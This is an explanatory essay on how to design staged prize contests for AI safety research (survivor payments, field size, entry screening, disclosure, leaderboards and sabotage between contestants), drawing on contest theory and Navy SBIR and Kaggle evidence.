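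Evening out effort across rounds can reduce the total effort a funder gets from a fixed budget. In the four-team example, a survivor payment of 30 leads finalists to put the same effort into both rounds, but total effort is 60. With no survivor payment, total effort is 75, and finalists put four times as much effort into the final as into the semifinal. A funder would rarely want a survivor payment above 30, because finalists would then work less in the final than in the semifinal.

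A funder may also want to stop a finalist from giving up when it falls behind. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models two contestants who make uncertain progress and can drop out if the gap becomes too large. Winner-take-all keeps the trailing contestant in longest only if the budget is small. With a larger budget, the organiser can divide the money so that both contestants stay. To do this, the funder would have to reserve some money for a runner-up that completes the final, because a team keeps any survivor payment it has already received even if it quits.

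### Reward for one round and working capital for the next

So far, survivor payments have served only as a reward for passing a round. The funder has to promise this reward in advance, but when it arrives and how the team spends it matter little. Survivor payments can also serve as working capital, the money a team needs to carry out the next round. They then have to arrive before that round starts, and their size should depend on the cost of the work, such as salaries and computing time for training a model.

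Most of the models above assume that contestants can always fund work that is worth doing, but small research groups often can't. Suppose that no team in the four-team example can spend more than 10 of its own money on either round.

Without survivor payments, each finalist would like to spend 25 but can spend only 10. This low spending makes a place in the final worth 40, so each team spends 10 in its semifinal, and total effort is 60. If the funder pays each finalist 10, the final prize falls to 80 and each finalist wants to spend 20, which it can now afford. Each team spends 7.5 in its semifinal, and total effort rises to 70. The winner's own effort rises from 20 to 27.5, so the payment also helps a funder that wants the best entry.

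A team could try to borrow against its chance of winning, but a bank would struggle to judge the chances of an unproven alignment method. The funder has just scored the team's work, so it can better decide whether to advance the money. DARPA's payments of $2 million to each team that reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge could serve both purposes.

Survivor payments also help risk-averse contestants. The models above mostly assume that contestants care only about their average profit, but a team may not want a gamble that would bankrupt it one time in four. The table shows a team's possible outcomes in the original four-team example, where cash is not limited.

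| Result | Chance | Profit with no survivor payment | Profit with a payment of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses in the semifinal | 50% | −6.25 | −7.5 |
| Loses in the final | 25% | −31.25 | −17.5 |
| Wins | 25% | 68.75 | 62.5 |

The payment nearly halves the largest loss and raises the average profit, both of which give a cautious team more reason to enter.

Moldovanu and Sela suspected that several prizes would be best for sufficiently risk-averse contestants, but did not prove it. Olszewski and Siegel later proved a version of this for large contests. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) finds a similar pattern for loss-averse contestants, who mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. Beyond a certain point, the best prizes become more equal as loss aversion increases.

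Large AI companies can fund their own work in the final round and absorb the loss if they don't win. A contest that pays only the winner therefore favours them over university groups and independent researchers, even if the smaller teams have better ideas. A funder that wants entries from both could pay every finalist enough to cover a smaller team's costs, though some of that money would go to companies that don't need it.

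### Follow-on contracts

The final prize can be cash or a contract for further work, which is worth the profit the winner expects to make on it. A $1 million contract with an expected profit of 10% motivates about as much effort as $100,000 in cash.

Offering the winner a follow-on contract can be cheap for the funder if it needs the further work anyway. In the four-team example, suppose the contract would bring the winner a profit of 20, which the funder would otherwise have had to pay another supplier. The funder can then pay each finalist 10 and reduce the cash prize to 80, while keeping 100 at stake in the final. Total effort rises to 85, and each entrant's expected gain to 8.75.

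But the team with the best idea may not be the best one to carry it out, and another supplier might do the work for less. To balance rewarding ideas against keeping costs down, Che and colleagues find that the buyer should favour the inventor when awarding the contract if the idea is valuable enough, and put the inventor at a disadvantage if its value is below a certain threshold. This makes a valuable idea much more profitable than a mediocre one, which encourages effort that the buyer can't observe.

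In Che and colleagues' model, the main reward is a follow-on contract, and cash supplements it only for ideas of especially high value. This suits a developer that plans to use the winning alignment method in its own training, but it suits a charity less well because the charity may have no further work to offer. A follow-on contract also comes too late to help a team pay for the final.

### Evidence from the US Navy

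For decades, the US Navy has bought research through something close to a staged elimination contest, as part of the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. In Phase I, firms test whether an idea is technically feasible. In Phase II, they develop a prototype, and in Phase III, at most one firm wins a contract to deliver the product. The Navy pays for research in the first two phases, so a Phase II contract is both a survivor payment and working capital. The Phase III contract is the final prize.

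*An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2021) uses contract data to estimate how well this design works. The data, described in Bhattacharya's 2017 slides, cover Navy contracts from 2000 to 2012. About three-quarters of the contests had two or three firms in Phase I, and each firm almost always received between $70,000 and $80,000. Around 83% of contests reached Phase II, but only about 9% led to a delivery contract.

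The Navy ran the programme in only one form, so Bhattacharya could not compare different designs directly. He built a model of how firms choose their effort, estimated its parameters from the contracts, and then simulated other designs. In the model, Phase I effort improves a firm's chance of finding a feasible idea, which has some value v to the Navy. The Navy admits the best ideas to Phase II, where further effort tends to lower the cost c of delivering the product. Finally, the Navy buys from the firm with the largest surplus, v − c, provided that it is positive. In the 2017 version, the price is

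c + η × (the winner's surplus − the best rival's surplus),

where η is the firm's share, and the rival's surplus counts as zero if there is no useful rival. If a product is worth $12 million and costs $8 million to deliver, the best rival offers a surplus of $2 million, and η is one half, the Navy pays $9 million.

The contracts give evidence about each of these quantities. A $10 million delivery contract implies that the product cost less than $10 million to deliver and was worth more than that to the Navy. Bhattacharya also assumes that firms spend on research until another dollar would return less than a dollar. Under that assumption, larger Phase II budgets indicate more valuable ideas.

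According to a Microeconomic Insights summary of the published study, firms captured about half the surplus they generated. The outcome of Phase II was also much more uncertain than that of Phase I, so a firm that looked promising after Phase I could still easily fail. The simulations gave the following increases in social surplus, which is the value of the innovations minus the costs of delivery and research.

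| Change to the programme | Simulated increase in social surplus |
|---|---|
| Give firms 61% of the surplus | about 11% |
| Combine Phases I and II | 23% |
| Invite more contestants to the later phases | 25% |
| Make firms share Phase I breakthroughs with all competitors | 47% |

The best possible design would almost double the surplus, but it would give firms the entire surplus and charge them entry fees, which the Navy might find hard to do.

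Inviting more firms to the later phases helps because much of the uncertainty remains after the first cut, so each additional firm gives the Navy another chance of a successful product. Sharing breakthroughs lets several firms try to develop the best idea, including firms whose own ideas were worse.

These changes would still leave the Defense Department worse off. It has to pay for every additional Phase II contract, while firms keep part of any benefit. A larger share for firms also means a smaller share for the department. As a rough illustration that ignores research costs, suppose the surplus is 100 and the department keeps half. If it raises the firms' share to 61% and the surplus grows to 111, the department keeps only about 43, down from 50. To maximise its own benefit, the department would give firms 34% of the surplus and cut competition to about half its current level.

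Like the Defense Department, a company that buys attacks on its own model has little reason to care about contestants' profits. A government or charity that funds AI safety for the public benefit should care more about social surplus, so it has a stronger case for keeping more teams in the later rounds. That case is stronger for alignment methods, which are hard to judge early, than for attacks.

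The percentages are a poor guide to what an AI safety contest would gain. They come from simulations of one Navy programme and depend on firms choosing their effort as the model assumes, but some firms may have taken part partly to build a reputation or prepare for other contracts. The simulated changes could also increase the buyer's spending, whereas a funder with a fixed budget would have to cut the survivor payment or the final prize to pay for more finalists.

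### Teams that live on survivor payments

The Navy's programme is part of the wider SBIR programme, which has been criticised for repeatedly paying the same firms. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks described "SBIR mills", firms that have won hundreds of Phase I and Phase II awards. It argued that a programme meant to encourage new commercial technology had become a subsidy for established firms.

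Cohen (2026), in *Americas Seed Fund*, gives a more favourable account, based on a review by the US National Academies. For every dollar firms received through the Defense Department's programme, they attracted more than $4 of other funding from the department. Cohen treats repeat awards as a sign of accumulated ability, not abuse. But the $4 figure doesn't prove this, because firms that are good at winning one kind of government contract may also be good at winning others. The number of awards is also weak evidence unless compared with what the firms delivered.

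In an AI safety contest, a team may do enough to pass the first round, take the survivor payment and put little into the final. Delaying the payment until the team finishes would prevent this, but the team needs the money as working capital during the final. The funder could instead provide part of the payment as computing time for the final and release the rest in instalments as the team shows its work.

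## How many contestants to admit and how to choose them

Each extra contestant gives the funder another try at the problem, but makes the others less likely to win and so less willing to work. How many to admit depends on which effect is larger.

### Another try, but less work from each

Terwiesch and Xu show that the balance depends on the kind of problem. In some projects, quality depends mainly on the contestant's expertise and effort. In others, contestants offer ideas without knowing the funder's taste, or run many experiments and submit the best result. If the funder cares only about the best entry, open entry is best for projects based on ideas or experiments. When quality depends mainly on expertise and effort, it is best only if contestants' expertise varies enough relative to what effort can add. If the funder wants high average quality, open entry is not best for any of these projects.

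Searching for attacks on an AI model is like running many experiments. Suppose each contestant decides in advance how many attempts to make, and all attempts are equally promising. A contestant's chance of winning is then its share of all the attempts, as in the basic contest model with r = 1. If an attempt costs c and the prize is V, each of n contestants makes V(n − 1)/(n²c) attempts.

With a prize of $100,000 and a cost of $5,000 per attempt, two contestants make five attempts each, or 10 in total, while ten contestants make an average of 1.8 each, or 18 in total. On average, the best of 10 attempts is better than 91% of possible results and the best of 18 is better than 95%, so the larger field gives the funder a better winning entry.

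### Evidence from programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects using data from TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. TopCoder divided the entrants in each contest into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Everyone in a division had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but competed for rank mainly within their own room. Some people didn't turn up, so room sizes varied, nearly always between 15 and 20. The study could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after allowing for differences in skill. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 results, each for one room on one problem.

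| Score | Change with each additional contestant |
|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 points |
| Top score, all problems | −0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Top score, problems that draw on one field | −5.5 points |
| Top score, problems that combine several fields | +2.2 points |

The average score was about 283, so adding five contestants lowered it by about 8%. The top score was affected much less, as expected if a larger room has more chances of producing an exceptional solution.

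Extra tries helped most when contestants could not tell which approach would work. A problem about stacking playing cards into a bridge drew on a single field, and 82% of submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Research on alignment methods is probably more like the basketball problem, while writing routine test questions for a safety evaluation may be more like the card problem.

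There is good evidence that both effects exist, but a funder can't use it to choose between admitting two contestants and ten, because almost every room had at least 15. The gain of 2.2 points is also less than 1% of the average top score. Contestants had only 75 minutes, so they could vary how hard they concentrated but not how many months they worked.

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This fits Körpeoğlu and Cho's finding that some experts may work harder in a larger field.

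### The case for two contestants

Several economists have recommended much smaller contests. In 1995, Curtis Taylor modelled research tournaments in which firms pay for one attempt per period until a deadline, and the best result wins. Taylor argued for limiting entry because firms do less research when they face more rivals.

Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, look for the cheapest way to buy a given amount of research. The funder charges an entry fee equal to the profit that its weakest contestant would expect to make. Suppose the funder wants 20 attempts at $5,000 each, and every contestant has an entry cost of $10,000. Their formulas give these results for equally able contestants:

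| | Two contestants | Three contestants | Five contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize needed for 20 attempts | $200,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 |
| Fee from each contestant | $40,000 | $6,667 | None; the funder pays each $5,000 |
| Funder's net cost | $120,000 | $130,000 | $150,000 |

Two contestants are cheapest if the funder can collect a $40,000 fee from each, because the attempts cost $100,000 in every case and each additional contestant adds $10,000 in entry costs. Without fees, the funder would pay $200,000 with two contestants and $150,000 with three. A funder that wants small research groups to enter probably can't charge such fees, so it has a reason to admit a third contestant.

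Fullerton and McAfee also assume that the weakest contestant's costs do not fall relative to the average as the funder admits weaker contestants. This assumption fails if there is one strong contestant and several weaker ones with equal costs. If the strong contestant pays $5,000 per attempt and the others pay $10,000, admitting a second weaker contestant reduces the funder's net cost by about $3,300, even after counting that contestant's entry cost.

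Che and Gale (2003) also favour two contestants, but in a model without entry fees. Each firm develops an innovation and then names the prize it wants, and the buyer chooses the best combination of quality and price. The model assumes, unrealistically for most safety research, that quality depends only on effort, so adding a contestant does not add another chance of a lucky discovery.

### When contestants keep searching

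A researcher may stop after an excellent first result but try again after a poor one. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models this choice. Each contestant pays c for an attempt, sees how good the result is, and decides whether to submit it or try again. Contestants cannot see each other's results.

If there is no limit on attempts, contestants set a standard and submit the first result that meets it. Suppose a share p of all results meets the standard. One more attempt succeeds with probability p, and a successful entry then wins 1/n of the time, so the attempt is worth pV/n. Contestants keep trying until this is no more than the cost c, which gives

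p = nc/V.

If the prize is $100,000 and each attempt costs $5,000, each of two contestants keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 10%, which takes 10 attempts on average. With ten contestants, each stops at a result in the top 50%, which takes two. Either field makes 20 attempts on average, at a total cost equal to the prize, but the winning result is slightly better with two contestants because they are more selective. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that, when attempts are unlimited, two contestants are best for any distribution of quality.

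A deadline or a limit on computing time can reverse this. The table compares unlimited attempts with a maximum of two per contestant, using their equations for contestants who can go back to an earlier result.

| | Two contestants, no limit | Ten contestants, no limit | Two contestants, two attempts each | Ten contestants, two attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results that each contestant accepts at once | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 24% | Top 19% |
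| Total attempts, on average | 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Average percentile of the winning entry | 96.7 | 95.5 | 80 | 95 |
| Chance that the winner is a one-in-100 result | 19% | 18% | 3.5% | 17% |

With the limit, two contestants together spend only about $18,000 and keep the rest of the prize as profit. Ten contestants make about five times as many attempts and are about five times as likely to find something exceptional.

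Whether this justifies a larger field depends on how valuable the rare finds are. If a one-in-100 result is worth $1 million and other results are worth little, the larger field gains the funder about $130,000 on average. If it is worth only $100,000, the gain is about $13,000, which the cost of extra judging could easily cancel out. The funder could also offer two contestants a smaller prize, but Ozdenoren and Erkurt let the funder choose the best prize for each field size and still find that larger fields are better if attempts are limited and the best results are sufficiently rare and valuable.

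Their equations also correct a mistake in Taylor's paper, which claimed that contestants always become less selective as more rivals enter, but left out part of the effect. When attempts are limited and there are few rivals, a mediocre result has a reasonable chance of winning. Another rival reduces that chance, which can make it worth paying for a second attempt. In the example with a maximum of two attempts, each contestant accepts the top 24% of first results when there are two contestants and the top 16% when there are five. Beyond some point, each contestant's chance of winning is too small to justify paying for more attempts, and with 15 contestants each accepts the top 67%.

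*Search Contests* finds that a prize for last place reduces the number of attempts contestants make when attempts are unlimited. Each contestant keeps trying until a result falls in the top share given by c, the cost of an attempt, divided by the difference between the average prize and the last-place prize. If each of two finalists receives $10,000 and the winner another $80,000, they stop at a result in the top 12.5% and make 16 attempts in total on average, down from 20 if the winner took the full $100,000. The $20,000 guaranteed to the finalists becomes profit and buys no research. How the funder divides the other prizes has no effect in this model, so with ten contestants, nine equal prizes would draw as much work as a single prize of the same total.

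The model assumes that the funder values only the winning entry. If the funder also wants coverage, it loses useful findings when contestants discard their weaker results. Of the 20 attempts, it sees only two if there are two contestants, but ten if there are ten. If a quarter of the discarded attempts revealed minor flaws in an AI model, the two contestants would discard four or five useful findings. The funder could require contestants to submit a record of every attempt, or pay for each finding separately.

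### Choosing a shortlist

If contestants differ in ability, a funder can gain more by choosing the right ones than by adjusting the number. *When Everyone Can Submit* studies a funder that ranks all applicants accurately, admits the best few, and announces the ability of the best applicant it rejected. Admitting two contestants produces the best winning entry, though the size of the shortlist makes no difference to total effort. When there are many applicants, the winning entry with two contestants is 4/3 as good as it would be without a shortlist, which is the same improvement as in Moldovanu and Sela's contest with two finalists.

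*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* has a similar result for a funder that does not announce a cut-off. To maximize total effort, it recommends admitting up to 31.6% of applicants and giving equal prizes to all but the last-placed contestant.

The recommendation for total effort looks unreliable. According to the paper, total effort under this design grows in proportion to the number of applicants, even though the budget stays the same. But contestants can always do nothing, so on average they will not put in more effort than the prizes are worth. Total effort therefore can't keep growing unless ability has no upper limit. The earlier result that the best shortlist for total effort grows with the number of applicants depends on the same calculation.

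Real funders also make mistakes when they rank applicants, and if they pick only two, one bad choice can leave a strong team with no serious rival. Similarly, the simulations of the Navy's programme favoured more firms in the later phases because first-phase results gave little indication of which products would succeed. Two finalists make most sense when the funder already has good evidence about ability and the contestants can make many attempts.

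Admitting more people does not necessarily help the funder find the most able, either. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, find that when contestants can choose how much risk to take, their risk-taking limits how much a funder gains from a wider field. This matters less to a funder that wants only one exceptional result, because a successful gamble is as useful as any other success. It matters more if the winner gets a follow-on contract, because the funder then needs a team that can repeat its performance.

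### Open entry or invitation

*Contests with endogenous entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2015) models potential contestants who face an entry cost and decide whether to enter without knowing what the others will do. In this model, inviting fewer people can increase total effort.

For example, with a prize of $100,000, an entry cost of $10,000 and r = 1, three equally able invited contestants all enter and together spend about $66,700 on competitive effort. If the funder instead opens the contest to hundreds, each enters with a small probability, and between three and four enter on average. Sometimes far more enter and waste money on entry costs, and about 3% of the time nobody enters. Average total effort falls to about $61,000.

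In theory, telling contestants how many others have entered should not change average total effort in this setting. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin tested this in a laboratory in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (2019). Announcing the number made little difference when entry was attractive, but raised total spending when people had a good alternative and few entered. A funder that invites only a few teams may therefore benefit from announcing the number.

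### Ways to control admission

A funder can combine several of the following tools. For instance, it could invite some established teams and keep a few places for newcomers who pass a qualifying task.

| Tool | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Deters people with little chance of winning, and raises money | Also deters good teams with little cash |
| Refundable deposit | Deters careless entries at little cost to serious teams | The funder must decide which entries deserve a refund |
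| Qualifying task | Gives direct evidence of ability | Takes applicants' time, and may test the wrong skill |
| Proof of work done | Moves some of the cost of testing to the contestant | Contestants may fake or select their records |
| Invitation | Keeps the field small and saves judging time | Misses people the funder has never heard of |

Terwiesch and Xu find that, for projects that depend on ideas or experiments, a funder who wants the best entry should charge no entry fee and may gain by covering part of contestants' entry costs. Experiments suggest that people respond to such costs, but less than theory predicts. Boosey and colleagues paid people who stayed out of a contest, which has the same effect on the decision as a fee. Fewer people entered when the payment was higher, but entry was below the predicted level when the payment was low and above it when the payment was high.

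If the funder does want to charge, an auction may not select the strongest contestants, even though they have the most to gain from a place. Suppose the highest bidders get in and all pay the highest losing bid. A strong firm should consider what a place would be worth if it only just got in. All its rivals would then be even stronger, so the place might be worth little. By Fullerton and McAfee's formula, if firms' costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, this exactly cancels the strong firm's advantage. Every firm then bids the same amount, so the funder can't use the bids to tell them apart.

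Fullerton and McAfee's 1999 article proposes an auction that selects the most qualified contestants. Every applicant pays its bid, whether or not it gets in. A qualifying task works similarly, because applicants lose the time they spend on it even if they fail. For a red-teaming contest, the task could be to break an older model that the funder can test automatically.

A refundable deposit works better for keeping out large numbers of worthless entries. Suppose a careless entry costs $2 to produce and has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $100,000. It wins $100 on average, so people will submit as many as they can. If the funder requires a $200 deposit and keeps it for 90% of careless entries, each one loses more than $80 on average. A serious team with a 2% risk of wrongly losing its deposit expects to pay only $4. The funder can spend the deposits it keeps on judging.

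As proof of work done, the funder could require a team to show that its attack succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, or that its alignment method worked on a small model. The funder can make such records harder to fake by hosting the AI model and keeping the logs.

### When AI agents make attempts cheap

*When Everyone Can Submit* reports that after ChatGPT's release, competition rose sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, and on Freelancer, a marketplace for online work. Companies that pay for reports of software flaws have seen a similar surge in submissions. AI agents can reduce the work of producing an entry much more than the work of judging it.

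Suppose agents cut the cost of an attempt from $5,000 to $50. For a $100,000 prize, Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formula then gives 2,000 attempts in total, up from 20. If contestants can measure their own results, they can submit only their best, and the judges need not see the rest. With two contestants, each would submit a result from the top 0.1% of attempts. With ten, each would submit one from the top 0.5%. The winner would be above the 99.9th percentile in both cases, so the number of contestants would hardly affect the best entry.

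Contestants could screen their own attacks, because an agent can run each one and keep the best. With an alignment method, they may have no good way to tell which of their attempts succeeded, and so may submit them all. If an expert review costs $500, judging 2,000 entries would cost $1 million, ten times a $100,000 prize. The funder would have to limit entries per team, and check identities or take deposits to keep one team from entering under many names.

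Giving contestants an automatic test lets them discard weak entries themselves, but errors in the test matter more when contestants can easily make many attempts. Suppose the test wrongly passes one worthless attack in 500. A contestant who makes 10 worthless attempts has about a 2% chance of getting at least one through, while one who makes 1,000 has about an 86% chance. The funder should therefore test finalists again, in a way that contestants could not practise against.

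A large field may also bring fewer independent attempts than the number of teams suggests. Ten teams whose agents are built on the same language model may all try much the same ideas. A funder might learn more from three teams with different models and methods, and can select for this when it sends invitations. Agents may also make qualifying tasks less useful, because passing a task that an agent can complete for $50 no longer shows that the applicant has unusual skill or has put in much work.

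## Holding back, sabotage and collusion between contestants

Contestants can improve their chances without doing better work. They can hold back finished work until it counts for more, damage a rival's entry, or make deals with each other. Cutting the field to a few finalists can make all three more tempting.

### Saving finished work for the final

In the first round of a staged contest, a team only needs to do well enough to advance. Suppose a red-teaming team has found 12 flaws in an AI model, expects seven to be enough to reach the final, and knows that the final will count only flaws reported there. Its best strategy is to save the other five for the final. If it reported them in the first round, they would not count in the final, and rivals would see how strong the team is.

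Counting only new work in the final can encourage teams to hold back flaws they find in the first round, because an unreported flaw still looks new. The rule works better if the funder also switches to a different AI model for the final, so that most saved flaws lose their value. If the funder can't switch models, it can encourage early reporting by crediting only the first team to report each flaw and by carrying some first-round points forward.

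Suppose each of three rivals has a 20% chance of reporting a particular flaw before the final. A team that holds the flaw back then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of still getting credit for it. If the funder carries forward a little over half of first-round points, the team does better to report the flaw at once. Without the first-finder rule, the funder might have to carry forward nearly all the points.

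If everything carries forward, however, teams may do all their work in the first round, as in the earlier example with four teams. *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments* supports a compromise. In its model, the organiser should always give first-period performance some weight in the second period, and the right weight depends on how accurately they can measure performance.

Some evidence suggests that contestants don't always hold back. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied 57 contests on Kaggle, the data-science website, and found that submissions that clearly raised the top score arrived at a steady rate. If teams had been hiding their best work, these submissions would have bunched near the deadline. Teams may have submitted early because Kaggle scores each submission on data they can't see, so they learn something by submitting. A funder could encourage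 early submissions in the same way, by giving useful feedback only on submitted work. But these contests had a single deadline, so teams had no later round to save work for.

A team may also withhold its best solution from the contest and negotiate with the sponsor afterwards. The economists Ding and Wolfstetter showed in 2011 that contestants can gain by doing this. If the prize is only $100,000, for example, a team might be tempted to withhold an alignment method worth $1 million to a developer. Offering the winner a follow-on contract would reduce the temptation.

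### What finalists learn about each other

Finalists also learn from early results how strong their opponents are. In a two-team final with r = 1, a team works hardest when it believes its opponent is equally strong. Each team therefore wants to exaggerate any difference in strength, the stronger one so that its opponent gives up and the weaker one so that its opponent relaxes.

The table shows how much this can matter. The prize is worth $100,000 to the strong team and $50,000 to the weak one, which has the same effect as giving the weak team twice the strong team's costs. A team knows its opponent's true strength, but the opponent may be mistaken about the team's.

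| Expected profit in the final | Opponent thinks it is half as strong as it is | Opponent knows the truth | Opponent thinks it is twice as strong as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team | $41,800 | $44,400 | $51,400 |
| Weak team | $9,400 | $5,600 | $4,300 |

Jun Zhang (2008; not the Zhang who studied convex costs) analysed a contest with this kind of final in *Simultaneous Signaling in Elimination Contests*. Finalists see each other's first-round effort. Strong contestants put more effort into the first round than they would if everyone's strength became public automatically, and weak contestants put in less.

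Sometimes no stable pattern of this kind exists. Doing less in the first round saves a weak contestant money and leads its opponent to try less hard in the final. If these gains outweigh the greater risk of elimination, every weak contestant wants to look slightly weaker than it is, and first-round effort no longer reveals ability.

If the final has no noise, the incentives reverse. Two equal finalists then compete away the whole prize, as in Moldovanu and Sela's model. But suppose finalists A and B both value the prize at $100,000, and A believes that B values it at only $50,000. A will never spend more than $50,000, so B can win by spending slightly more. Strong contestants therefore want to look weak, while weak ones want to look strong because an equally weak opponent may then give up. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* shows that, as a result, some contestants of different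 ability produce the same first-round output. This makes it harder for a funder to choose the best finalists.

*The Role of Information Revelation in Elimination Contests* (Zhang and Wang, 2009) compares several disclosure rules. If the organiser reveals all first-round results, there is no equilibrium in which equally able contestants behave alike and first-round effort fully reveals ability. Of the rules compared, revealing nothing produces the most total effort.

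Telling finalists who survived can cause problems, even if they learn nothing else. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies contests in which everyone competes together and those who make the most effort advance. What a finalist can infer about the other survivors depends on its own effort. Contestants can exploit this, so there is no equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy and the more able always work harder. Drawing each finalist from a separate group avoids the problem, because a contestant's effort then gives it no information about the winners of other groups.

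An ordinary elimination contest may still work despite these results, and Sun and colleagues suspect that a less tidy equilibrium exists. But a funder should be cautious about treating first-round scores as a measure of ability, especially if it publishes them. Telling each team only whether it advanced is a reasonable default when the final is between a few teams.

The best policy also depends on what the funder wants. *Disclosure and Favoritism in Sequential Elimination Contests* (Fu and Wu, 2022) finds this for two-stage contests. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) shows a similar conflict, between total effort and the highest individual effort, when contestants act one after another. With three equal contestants, r = 1 and a prize of $100,000, total effort is about $66,700 if nobody sees the others' effort. It rises to $75,000 if the first contestant acts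 publicly before the other two, and to $78,900 if all three act in turn and in public, because early contestants do more to discourage later ones. But the highest individual effort falls from $37,500 when only the first contestant acts publicly to $35,900 when all three do. These figures apply more to contests with staggered entries than to rounds in which everyone works at once.

### When to hide success and share the prize

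Disclosure matters in a different way when nobody knows whether the task is possible, because a rival's failure suggests that it may be impossible and so discourages the other contestants. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies this problem for a funder that needs one success and gains nothing from a second.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of alignment method can work at all. If it can, each attempt succeeds half the time. Two teams can each make up to two attempts, one after the other. Each attempt costs $9,000, and the prize is $100,000.

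If the funder announces successes and gives the whole prize to the first team to succeed, both teams make a first attempt. If both fail, each team can tell from the lack of an announcement, and the chance that the method can work falls to 20%. A second attempt would then have a 10% chance of success. A success would earn $75,000 on average, since both teams might succeed together and split the prize. The second attempt is therefore worth $7,500, which is less than it costs, so both teams stop.

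Suppose the funder hides all results until the end and splits the prize equally among the teams that succeed. A team whose first attempt failed doesn't know how its rival did, so it puts the chance that the method can work at one in three. Its second attempt therefore has a one in six chance of succeeding. If the method can work, the rival has a three in four chance of succeeding by the end, so a team that succeeds earns $62,500 on average. The second attempt is now worth about $10,400, and both teams continue. The funder's chance of getting a working method rises from 37.5% to about 47%.

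| Value of a second attempt after every known attempt has failed | First success takes the prize | Successful teams share the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Funder announces successes | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Funder hides results | $6,250 | $10,400 |

Neither hiding results nor sharing the prize helps by itself. If the funder hides results but still gives the whole prize to the first team to succeed, each team has to worry that a rival has already won. If the funder shares the prize but announces successes, teams are still just as discouraged when nobody has succeeded.

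Halac and colleagues find that announcing successes and paying only the first is best when everyone knows the task is possible, or when the teams' approaches are so different that the others learn nothing from one team's failure. Hiding results and splitting the prize equally suits research where success is uncertain and the teams' ideas are related, especially if success would be very valuable. In some cases, it is best to announce nothing until a certain number of teams have succeeded.

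A staged contest makes it harder to hide teams' results from one another. If a team survives the first cut after a failed attempt, it can infer that others probably failed too. The funder could avoid this by letting teams make all their attempts before the first cut.

### Public leaderboards

Kaggle shows every team's best score throughout a contest. To find out how this affects effort, Lemus and Marshall built a model in which contestants decide after each submission whether another is worth making. They estimated the model's parameters from the 57 contests, which averaged 894 teams and a prize of about $30,500, and then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard.

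In the simulations, the leaderboard increased submissions by about 21% and the top score by 1.7%. It helped most when submissions were expensive relative to the prize, or when strong teams' scores varied widely so that the lead changed often. The leaderboard lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests.

In the Kaggle data, teams were also more likely to stop as they fell further behind. After a submission that clearly raised the top score, teams outside the final top ten submitted about 4% less, while those in the top ten submitted about 5% more. This pattern is better for a funder that wants the best entry than for one that wants coverage, since even weak teams may find flaws that others miss.

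Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 220 students to 44 contests of five. Each contest lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions. Half the contests had a leaderboard. These averaged about 39 submissions, compared with about 8 in the others, and had higher top scores.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of seeing rivals' scores. Students without a leaderboard received no feedback, even on their own work, whereas in the simulations contestants always knew their own scores. A funder could give private feedback without showing a ranking.

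The Kaggle results are compatible with Zhang and Wang's case for secrecy, because the Kaggle contests were large, allowed many attempts and had no elimination. A funder could reasonably use a leaderboard in a large open round and keep scores private in a final between two or three teams.

Prizes can also encourage teams to reveal progress. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) used a model and a randomised trial, and found in both that contests can do better when prizes depend on what happens during the contest as well as on final rank. For example, a funder could reserve part of the budget for the team that leads halfway through.

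### Why contestants sabotage each other

A contestant can win by raising its own score or by lowering a rival's. In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear showed that a larger gap between the winner's and loser's pay encourages both.

Suppose two equal teams compete and each extra point of lead raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the winner gets $40,000 more than the loser, a point is worth $400 to a team, whether the team gains it or its rival loses it. Each team therefore increases both work and sabotage until another point of lead from either would cost it $400.

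In this example, each extra point of work costs $20 more than the one before, so the tenth costs $200 and the twentieth $400. Sabotage costs twice as much. The table shows what happens when the funder doubles the gap.

| For each team | Gap of $40,000 | Gap of $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained through work | 20 | 40 |
| Points lost to sabotage | 10 | 20 |
| Final score | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of work | $4,000 | $16,000 |
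| Cost of sabotage | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The final score doubles, but each team spends four times as much on sabotage. The funder bears part of this cost, since teams will enter only if they expect the prizes to cover it. Lazear concluded that employers should make pay more equal when workers can harm each other. In a staged contest, moving money from the final prize to survivor payments would reduce sabotage in the final but make it more tempting in the first round.

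Sabotaging a single rival is also worth less in a larger field. Kai Konrad pointed out in 2000 that a contestant who sabotages one rival also helps all the others. In the basic contest model with n equal contestants and r = 1, destroying $1 worth of one rival's work is worth 1/(n − 1) dollars to the saboteur. That is $1 in a field of two, 33 cents in a field of four and about 5 cents in a field of 20. Sabotage in a large first round therefore has to be very cheap to be worthwhile, unless it hurts every rival at once, for example by disabling the scoring system for everybody else.

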